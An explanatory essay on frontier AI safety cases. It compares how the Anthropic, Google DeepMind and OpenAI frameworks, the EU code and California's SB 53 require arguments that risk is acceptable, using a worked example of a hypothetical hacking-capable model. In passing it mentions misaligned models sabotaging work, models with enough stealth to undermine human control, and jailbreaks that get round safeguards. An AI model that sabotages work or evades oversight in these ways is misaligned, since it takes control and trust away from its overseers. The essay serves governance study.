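# Does requiring safety cases keep frontier AI safety frameworks focused on substance?

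## What a safety case is and how it differs from a checklist

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, operators must submit one to a regulator before building or running a plant. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. They reason that a developer has to explain why its tests matter in order to argue that a model is safe, whereas it can complete a checklist and learn little about the danger. Completing the steps a requirement lists, whether or not they make the system safer, is called checkbox compliance.

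The decision is usually about deployment, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. This can include a company's use of its own model. A deployment decision determines who gets the model, in what form and with which safeguards.

Many developers have already partly committed themselves to a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one. Buhl and colleagues want the safety case both to confirm that the company followed its framework and to explain why following it keeps risk acceptable. For example, the case should explain why a model that scores below some capability threshold is safe to release.

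### The parts of the argument

A safety case starts from a top-level claim about an outcome. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the claim is that a hypothetical model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Nobody can check such a claim directly, so the case breaks it into sub-claims and gives an argument that these are together enough to establish it. The sub-claims are divided in the same way until each branch ends in evidence, such as a test result or an expert's analysis. The case also states its context, which is the system version, users, safeguards and time period it covers. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reader is to assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

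Safety cases commonly use one of two layouts. Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) comes from the London firm Adelard, whose *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can judge true or false, an argument as a description of the approach to supporting it, and evidence as a reference to something like a reliability report. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, draws the same reasoning as a diagram. Claims are "goals" in rectangles, the reasoning between them is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and references to evidence are "solutions" in circles. Separate symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications, and a hollow diamond marks a branch left undeveloped. The notation forbids loops, so no claim can support itself.

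Neither layout makes an argument good. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a British club of safety engineers, states that using the notation does not show that what it records is true. Adelard's examples of claims include "Unit testing is complete" and "Training materials have been reviewed", which could just as well appear on a checklist. Adelard also lets authors leave out the argument and attach evidence directly to a claim when the step is obvious to the intended audience. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan object to a published AI example that leaves out the argument for its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Their objection holds even under Adelard's rule, because the step from a set of test scores to "no risk" is not obvious.

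The remaining part is the defeater, a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument or contradict a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. Under the procedure in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), if an investigation can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it targets stays unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim.

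People building a case for a system tend to interpret the evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore makes the search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) a documented part of the work, and suggests writing a countercase, a full argument that the top-level claim is false. This work can also become a formality if authors list weak doubts and rebut each one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) includes such "confidence-inflating" defeaters among the things that undermine evaluation, and proposes recording the reasons for dismissing a doubt so that a reviewer can audit them.

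### Evidence about the system and evidence about the work

Product evidence concerns the system itself, such as test results or measured behaviour. Process evidence concerns how people built and managed it, such as completed reviews or staff training. For example, *On Software Certification* notes the oddity that regulators test a baby walker to certify it, but certify a pacemaker using general standards for how companies develop software. In *Scientific Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby gives an unkind summary of the thinking behind such standards: since developers cannot demonstrate how well they have done, "we'll show how hard we've tried".

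Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a large gap between showing that a team followed a good process and showing that its software has the required integrity. They propose an explicit argument about the product to narrow it. Process evidence is still useful. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, distinguish direct evidence, which bears on the claim itself, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is credible. For example, a model's failure on a hacking test is direct evidence, but it means little without backing evidence that the people who ran the test were competent.

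### Goals, rules and the road to AI

Penny and colleagues use the example of a cliff to explain the difference between prescriptive and goal-setting rules. A prescriptive rule would require the owner to install a one-metre rail at the edge, while a goal-setting rule would require the owner to prevent people from falling over but let the owner choose how. HSE, Britain's national workplace safety regulator, describes British workplace law as "primarily goal-setting, not prescriptive".

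Checklists share a weakness with other prescriptive rules. An owner who has installed the required rail has met the duty, and if somebody falls anyway, the fault appears to lie with whoever wrote the rule. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, which makes them a poor guide where the technology is new. A goal-setting rule keeps the responsibility with the owner, but the regulator can no longer check compliance by measuring a rail and instead needs a reasoned justification, which the safety case provides. The drawback, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, is that outsiders can check compliance with a short public rule far more easily than they can check a long technical argument, parts of which may be confidential.

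*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s; Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction in Britain to 1965. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in design rules in other industries. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, soon listed military systems, offshore oil and rail alongside nuclear power as fields that required explicit safety cases. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues brought the idea to frontier AI, citing its use in six British industries. Buhl and colleagues published their paper the same year, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, announced a research programme on safety cases. AISI judged that capability tests were enough for the models of that time and that nobody could yet write a full safety case for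 much more advanced ones, so it planned to publish partial sketches.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aerospace, engineers develop a safety case alongside the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired, and an engine is safe because of decisions they made while developing it. AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at release. By then, the people writing the case have a costly product to defend, which gives them a reason to find the argument convincing.

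### One model, written up twice

Take an imaginary model, Larch, which its developer wants to offer to the public through a chat service. The worry is that Larch might let a person without hacking skills carry out a severe cyberattack. Suppose the company's framework calls for five steps. The record of compliance reads:

- Dangerous-capability evaluation run: yes
- Red team (a group that attacks the system on purpose to find weaknesses) held: yes
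- Training to refuse harmful requests completed: yes
- Staff trained in incident response: yes
- Results reported to the safety committee: yes

A reader can dispute whether each step took place, but Larch's record doesn't help settle whether the framework requires the right five steps. Every line is process evidence and would read the same if Larch had solved all the hacking tasks in the evaluation.

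Now suppose that the developer writes up the same work as a safety case:

- Top-level claim: for the next six months, offering Larch through the chat service will not enable a person without hacking skills to carry out a severe cyberattack.
- Context: users reach Larch only through the chat service and cannot copy or retrain it.
- Argument: an unskilled attacker needs Larch to do the hard parts, so if Larch cannot do them, the attack fails.
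- Sub-claim 1: every route to a severe attack includes at least one of ten hard tasks. Evidence: an analysis by outside security specialists.
- Sub-claim 2: Larch failed all ten tasks under test. Evidence: the results of 200 attempts.
- Sub-claim 3: users will not get more out of Larch than the testers did. Evidence: the red team's log of its methods and hours.
- Defeater, aimed at sub-claim 3: the testers stopped each attempt after an hour and used no hacking tools, but a user could persist for a week and run such tools on Larch's advice.

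This is an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. A security specialist could attack sub-claim 1 by describing a route that avoids all ten tasks. Someone who follows AI progress might ask why the claim should hold for six months when users keep finding better ways to prompt a model. The defeater removes the reason to think that the 200 failures predict what users will achieve, though the failures themselves are not in dispute. The most obvious way for the developer to answer it is to repeat the tests with a week and a set of tools. If Larch then completes two of the tasks, the argument has failed, and the company must restrict access, build safeguards and base its argument on those, or withhold the model.

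This comparison overstates the safety case's advantage, because a careful developer could attach the test scores to a checklist, and a careless one could write "evaluation completed" under every sub-claim of a safety case and omit the defeater.

### Two questions and a test of substance

Whether safety cases are worth requiring therefore depends on two questions about how people behave. The first is whether having to argue that a system is safe produces scrutiny that a checklist does not. The second is whether the requirement becomes mere paperwork once companies learn how to satisfy it.

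Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, while granting that the effect of any safety activity is very hard to measure. Safety engineers have long used the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what their authors had already decided. Nuclear power has the longest experience with safety cases, and in June 2026 Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), was still trying to correct this habit. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced shorter guidance, meant to help operators return to documents they use in running a plant, "rather than documents produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". The reset is also partly about expense, since ONR wants new reactors sooner and at lower cost. But the guidance itself, ONR's *Safety cases*, has an appendix on the shortcomings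 of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in an accident.

A good safety case used to be fairly good evidence that the people who wrote it understood their system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this may no longer be true, because developers work under time pressure and AI tools can now generate documents that look coherent even if nobody has understood the subject.

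To tell scrutiny from paperwork, "substance" needs a meaning that an outsider can check. A safety case has substance if it meets three conditions:

1. The document could have come out the other way. Some result, had it occurred, would have kept the authors from their conclusion, as a single success on the ten tasks would have done for Larch.
2. Someone tried to refute it. The attempt counts only if that person had the skill, the access and a motive to succeed; AISI asks the same of red teams, whose failure to break a safeguard is worth little unless the team was capable and had good reason to try.
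3. A decision depended on it. Had the argument failed, the developer would have delayed, changed or cancelled the release. A case that the company finishes after it has fixed the launch date may fail here, however sound its reasoning.

A checklist can meet these conditions too. If one of Larch's five steps had read "Larch launches only if outside testers spend a week trying to get it to complete any of the ten tasks and fail", that step would have had more substance than many pages of argument.

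## What developers and governments now require

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a policy requiring the company to explain in writing how large the severe risks from its models are, or why they are acceptable. Only Google DeepMind calls this explanation a safety case in its main framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar explanation. California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, mostly requires developers to publish their methods and follow them.

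The requirements differ in whether the developer must argue that the risk is acceptable or only complete certain steps. They also differ in who writes the argument, who must challenge it, and what decision depends on it.

### Anthropic's promised case on misalignment

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", lists of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

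The second version, in October 2024, relied less on lists and more on arguments. Anthropic had originally specified its evaluations in advance, but now committed to making an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that predefined tests can miss new risks, and that the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also credits safety case methods with inspiring the new way of assessing capabilities and safeguards.

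The most ambitious promise concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In the 2024 wording, Anthropic expected to require a "strong affirmative case" on this risk once a model could automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to making this case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, a threshold called AI R&D-4. The company would have to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The explanation would cover the model's capabilities, the evidence on its alignment, the safeguards and the overall reasoning.

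That is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently below it.

Anthropic came close to having to write an affirmative case. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that had a much higher threshold for automated research and no promise of an affirmative case.

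### Risk reports in place of the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the demand for an argument is now among the recommendations. For example, a developer whose AI systems have wide access to sensitive assets "should make a strong argument" that those systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it, and it declines to commit to the recommendations as a whole. It reasons that the danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

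In the same revision, Anthropic stopped listing required safeguards for future capability levels. It had found such lists "overly rigid" and preferred to specify what sort of argument a developer should make, which is also how advocates of safety cases reason. Anthropic thus endorsed the method for all developers while withdrawing its own promise to use it.

Anthropic still makes one conditional promise. If it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or loses its lead. The decision to proceed does depend on an argument in this case, though Anthropic judges both the argument and the lead.

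The main replacement for the affirmative case is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic presents the evidence about the models, describes the safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic must also review its own record, including cases where it departed from the practices described in the previous report.

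Unlike a checklist, such a report gives readers reasoning to dispute, but its purpose differs from that of a safety case. The company may proceed despite a finding of high risk, as long as it explains why.

Anthropic's own specialists draft the report. Version 3.0 then assigned "separate internal reviewers" to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits only to seek comprehensive internal feedback and, usually, feedback from trusted outsiders. The change is small, but it means that specific reviewers no longer have the job of objecting, so a colleague who ignores a request for comments has not failed at a task in the way an appointed reviewer who raised nothing might have.

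Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other developers already create.

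The policy requires external review only when two conditions hold together:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model. Under version 3.4, this means that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", so that readers cannot meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each make this finding.

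Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review whether or not these conditions hold, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability evaluations, including the ways such evaluations can mislead. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. They see a nearly complete report and may publish their disagreements.

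An external review of one of Anthropic's risk reports would probably arrive too late to affect the current decision, though a critical one could embarrass the company or change its next decision. The chief executive and the officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the trust conduct theirs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

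About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance with the policy. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without judging whether any of them was right.

When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so staff may be using the model before the analysis appears.

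### The dispute over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. If a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have needed safeguards that he did not think it could build in time, so in practice it would have had to pause. Staff, including Karnofsky, therefore felt pressure to find that models fell below the thresholds, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. The requirements also directed effort to protections that were not achievable, when more modest work might have reduced risk more. Karnofsky sees it as an advantage that no finding in a risk report automatically blocks a release, because the authors can then be more candid.

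The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company judges its own argument. A developer that only has to convince itself, he writes, can always do so when the matter is important enough to it. For outsiders, the point of the old safety levels was that Anthropic would have to take the promised step, even if it proved expensive, or admit that it had not. Even readers who trust Anthropic, he adds, may not want OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments. He also sees the danger in a government veto over releases, which officials could use as leverage for other purposes. He wants the requirements to be more concrete until someone finds a process that people can trust.

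The policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant deployment decisions, so Mowshowitz goes too far when he says that it has no gate before deployment. But the policy does not name a finding that would oblige the officer to refuse, which leaves the decision to the officer's judgment.

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz both worry that companies have an incentive to read the evidence favourably when a launch depends on it. Karnofsky would reduce what a company loses by reporting bad news, while Mowshowitz would give it less room to interpret the requirement. Mowshowitz's approach brings back some of the weaknesses of prescriptive rules. Under Karnofsky's, people may write a report more honestly if it cannot stop a release, but decision-makers can also ignore it more easily.

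Williams and Freund, who give their own views and not GovAI's, have mixed views of Anthropic's new policy. They disliked it at first, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause, which makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They now think it is better for the company to be open about its constraints than to make a promise it would not keep. Even the old promise let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. They also value the reports for covering internal models and explaining why Anthropic decided to proceed.

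Their remaining complaint, which is close to Mowshowitz's, is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and so "will effectively be grading its own homework". They suggest that the company could easily have promised more, for instance by requiring the board's approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level. Anthropic has since given the trust the power to request a review, which addresses part of the complaint because someone other than the chief executive can now call in an outsider.

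### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" showing how the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The framework requires one once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, a threshold at which the model could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company has set these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research.

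The process has three stages. Staff first build safeguards and test them, for example with red teams. They then assess the remaining risk, including a safety case if the model has reached a critical level. Finally, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and external deployment may go ahead only if it is. If monitoring after release leads to a material change in the safety case, the same function reviews it again.

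This is a real gate, at least on paper, but several of its features limit what the safety case does.

A model below every threshold does not need a safety case. Google DeepMind considers such a model acceptable because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. That is an inability argument like the one for Larch, and it too depends on testers getting as much out of the model as users will. As precautions, the company gives the model tools and extra computing power during tests, and sets alert thresholds that should warn it before a model reaches a critical level. But it does not have to present its reasoning as a safety case, so the framework requires the least argument for the judgement that exempts a model from the rest of the process.

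Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers models with enough situational awareness and stealth that the company cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. When a model reaches this level, the company assesses the remaining risk, again without a safety case.

A safety case may also rest on what competitors do. For misuse, Google DeepMind can consider whether another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds less risk. Such a safety case could succeed while the total danger from AI remained high. Anthropic's framework allows a similar argument but, unlike Google DeepMind's, requires extra approval when the argument matters to the decision.

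For misuse risks, the safety case requirement applies to external deployment. For risks from automated AI research, it also applies to high-risk internal use, such as letting a model do that research. It does not apply to further development in either case, so it cannot halt training.

Google DeepMind's framework also does not identify the governance function. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, points out that the framework leaves open who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Outside experts may take part "as needed", but the framework does not specify when, in what role or with what information. The commentary still considers the update an improvement overall, largely because the new thresholds make the company respond to risks earlier.

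The safety case's role in the release decision has also changed. Under the approach that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February of that year, a model could go to general release only after a corporate governance body had reviewed and approved its safety case. Under the 2026 text, the governance function judges the remaining risk, with the safety case as a supplement. This may be only a change of wording, but if reviewers no longer have to approve the safety case itself, they can accept the risk on other grounds even when the safety case is unconvincing.

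### OpenAI's documented justification

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, chiefly SB 53 and the EU code. For each model the framework covers, OpenAI documents "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Systemic risks here include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The justification must include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

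The justification resembles a safety case, although OpenAI does not call this document one and uses the term in separate September 2026 guidelines on training runs. It has a top-level claim that the risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which it would fail partly serve as defeaters. For instance, outsiders who knew that OpenAI's argument depended on attackers lacking a certain tool would know to watch for that tool. These conditions are most useful if they are specific, but the framework sets no standard for how specific they must be.

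The evidence comes from testing which tier of capability a model reaches. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. The exception is manipulation, for which OpenAI is still developing an approach and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

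OpenAI's newer framework does not assign anyone to write the justification or to argue against it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, makes recommendations that inform the justification. External experts contribute "as available and appropriate", and elsewhere the company says only that it "may" seek their input. OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, also remains in force. In it, the company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and then advises the leadership, which decides whether to deploy. Anthropic's internal reviewers have roughly the same advisory role.

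### Public rules, voluntary and binding

Governments first obtained promises of this kind at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay within them. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and do not include a promise to produce a safety case. Signatories also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a company could comply by reporting that they do not.

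The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) contains the clearest public demand for an argument. Before a signatory puts one of the most capable models on the EU market, it must write a model report that justifies in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable. The report must state the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and how the company decided to proceed, including any outside influence on the decision. OpenAI's wording is close to the code's. The code also calls for independent evaluators to test the model, with exceptions, for example when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

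Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The code is one way to show that they have done so, and a company that does not sign must show it by other means. Providers send the model report to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question it but does not have to approve it before the model's release.

SB 53 is binding and requires less argument. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds and uses outside evaluators. Before it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessment. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law does not require the developer to justify the conclusion that the risk is acceptable.

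However, SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises safety cases in that framework is legally bound to produce them, at least until it amends the text and publishes its reasons. This gives companies a reason to be careful about where they put their promises. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI also keeps its legal framework separate from its older policy, though it put the documented justification in the legal one. Google DeepMind does not appear to have separated the two, according to the GovAI commentary. If Google relies on the Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, its commitment to write safety cases may be enforceable in California even though the law does not require them.

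The most recent measures focus more on who checks developers. In September 2026 California enacted laws on AI assessors and auditors. That month several companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors first.

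How much an auditor adds depends on what the auditor is asked to do. Checking whether a company followed its framework repeats Anthropic's annual procedural review. To judge whether the risk is acceptable, an auditor needs an argument to examine, and someone must have required the company to write it.

In its report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a British House of Commons committee recommended what safety evidence developers should produce before release. The recommendations do not bind developers, and the government may reject them.

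### The four questions side by side

| Text | Must the developer argue that risk is acceptable? | Who writes the argument? | Who must challenge it? | What depends on it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | It must assess the risk and explain why it is proceeding; it needs a "strong argument" only when clearly in the lead | Company specialists | Internal staff, by giving feedback; outsiders under stated conditions | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer's decision on deployment and development | Voluntary |
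| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Yes, once a model reaches a critical level | Not specified | An unnamed internal governance function | External release and some internal uses | Voluntary, but possibly enforceable through SB 53 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Not specified | Nobody by name; the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | Deployment | Written to meet legal duties |
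| Seoul commitments | No; it must set thresholds and stay within them | Does not apply | Nobody | Does not apply | Voluntary |
| EU code | Yes | The developer | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions; the AI Office can question the report | Release on the EU market | Voluntary route to meeting a binding duty |
| SB 53 | No; it must publish a framework, follow it and report | Does not apply | Nobody | Does not apply | Binding |

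### No agreed standard for a good enough argument

None of the texts that call for an argument specifies how good it must be. Anthropic recommends a "strong" one. Google DeepMind wants the risk at an "acceptable level" and acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, in which it balances safety with innovation. OpenAI relies on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The EU code requires each company to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. By contrast, the sketch by Buhl and colleagues specified a probability, so a reader could at least ask whether the evidence supported it.

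A numerical target would not settle the matter, since nobody can yet measure most of these risks that precisely. Nuclear regulators also have the authority to tell an operator that its case is inadequate. Anthropic itself concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards organisations could start doing this on a voluntary basis before national regulators take over.

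Until such a body exists, the most useful standard may be one that the developer sets for itself in advance. The EU code and OpenAI's framework both require a developer to write down what would make its justification fail. If the developer makes this list precise and shows it to outsiders, they can hold the developer to it without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

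## The theoretical arguments for and against requiring safety cases

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. In *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, written for AISI, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argue that a safety case can show decision-makers that a system is safe. Both papers rely on reasoning about how developers and reviewers will behave, so their arguments are only as strong as their assumptions about that behavior.

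### The burden of proof

Requiring a safety case changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from the opening section, fails nine of its ten hacking tasks and gets halfway through the tenth. If a regulator has to prove danger before it can block a release, the developer can probably release Larch. But if the developer has to show that Larch is safe, it can't release the model until it has explained the tenth result or added safeguards.

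Buhl and colleagues think the developer should carry this burden because it knows more about its model than a regulator does and has more money and AI expertise. A regulator that prescribed the steps itself would need to know which ones work, and experts have little confidence about that yet.

The burden of proof matters only if somebody can reject the safety case. Nuclear and rail regulators can, because they withhold a licence until they approve it. For AI, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describe a process in which a red team and then a decision-maker review the case. Either can reject it and return it to its writer with feedback. For now they expect safety cases to be most useful for decisions inside companies, where the writer, the decision-maker and often the red team answer to the same management.

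Sending a safety case back makes sense if the writer uses the feedback to fix the model or the argument, but it also gives a bad case more chances to be accepted. If reviewers mistakenly accept a bad case one time in ten, and the developer only rewords it between attempts, the chance that it gets through within five independent reviews is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That chance should be lower if reviewers remember the previous version, though it may be higher if they are tired of holding up a launch.

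### Reasoning that others can attack

Critics can examine an argument more easily when it is written down. Buhl and colleagues expect this to expose gaps in risk assessments, which are likely to contain errors because the field is so new. A written argument should also help people see where they disagree. Two managers who differ over releasing Larch may find that they agree about the test results and disagree only about whether users will be more persistent than the testers were. If a safeguard later stops working, the company can trace which claims relied on it.

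Buhl and colleagues call a capable reviewer essential and warn decision-makers not to rely too heavily on safety cases until they have one. They would like reviewers to have expertise in both frontier AI and risk assessment, enough time, the power to demand information, and access to the model. Inside a company, some of these qualities conflict with independence. An ethics board can be fairly independent, but its members may have little time and little hands-on experience with the model, while a safety team has that experience but is less independent. Buhl and colleagues add that using safety cases may be inadvisable if the field doesn't solve its technical and institutional problems.

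The written argument also has to be the one that persuaded the developer. If a company decides to launch for commercial reasons and then commissions a justification, a critic can refute the document without addressing the real reason for the decision. Critics may also miss omissions, because it is easier to attack a written claim than to notice a danger the document never mentions. Frontier models have so many uses that nobody can assess every risk scenario individually, so most safety cases will leave something out.

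Outside reviewers sometimes notice what others have missed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, cites an external review that found a missile defence system vulnerable to an inadvertent launch. Someone involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. That is one person's explanation of one success, but it supports the idea that a reviewer's motive matters.

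### A duty that outlasts the technology

A rule that names a particular test loses its value once the test no longer suits newer models, and regulators may need years to replace it. Until then, developers have little incentive to do more than the rule requires. A duty to argue that a model is safe names no test, so it stays useful as the evidence and methods change. The resulting safety case can also guide decisions after release. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) posted on social media. The incident team can check whether the safety case already covers such an attack, and so whether the safeguards are still sufficient.

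Safety cases will also need different kinds of argument as models become more capable. According to Buhl and colleagues, early safety cases can be inability arguments like the one for Larch. Once a model is capable of causing serious harm, its developer must instead argue that control measures prevent the harm, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. Buhl and colleagues say there are no well-established methods for supporting these arguments, so developers may be required to write safety cases when no one is able to. They say a company should not deploy such a model until it can write an adequate case.

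Reviewers face a similar difficulty, because they must judge unfamiliar kinds of argument without an accepted standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no stable scientific consensus and that its emerging safety practices often depart from established risk management. Two competent reviewers could therefore read the same argument about a new safeguard and disagree, with no settled practice to appeal to.

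Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to work better than fixed rules under certain conditions: rules are hard to write and slow to change, the risk is high, developers know far more than regulators, and the industry consists of a few companies that can afford the extra cost. They think frontier AI meets these conditions fairly well, but accept that regulators should also set specific rules for better-understood risks.

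However, they do not conclude which approach is easier to game. A company can evade a rule by finding a gap in the wording, or a safety case requirement by getting an inadequate argument past a reviewer who relies on judgement. They also see ways for industry to capture the regulator under either approach, since companies can lobby the people who write rules and a subjective review leaves more room for favours. Flexibility and the developer's expertise, two of the leading advocates' main reasons for preferring safety cases, therefore have little bearing on whether the requirement would turn into paperwork.

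### How small doubts add up

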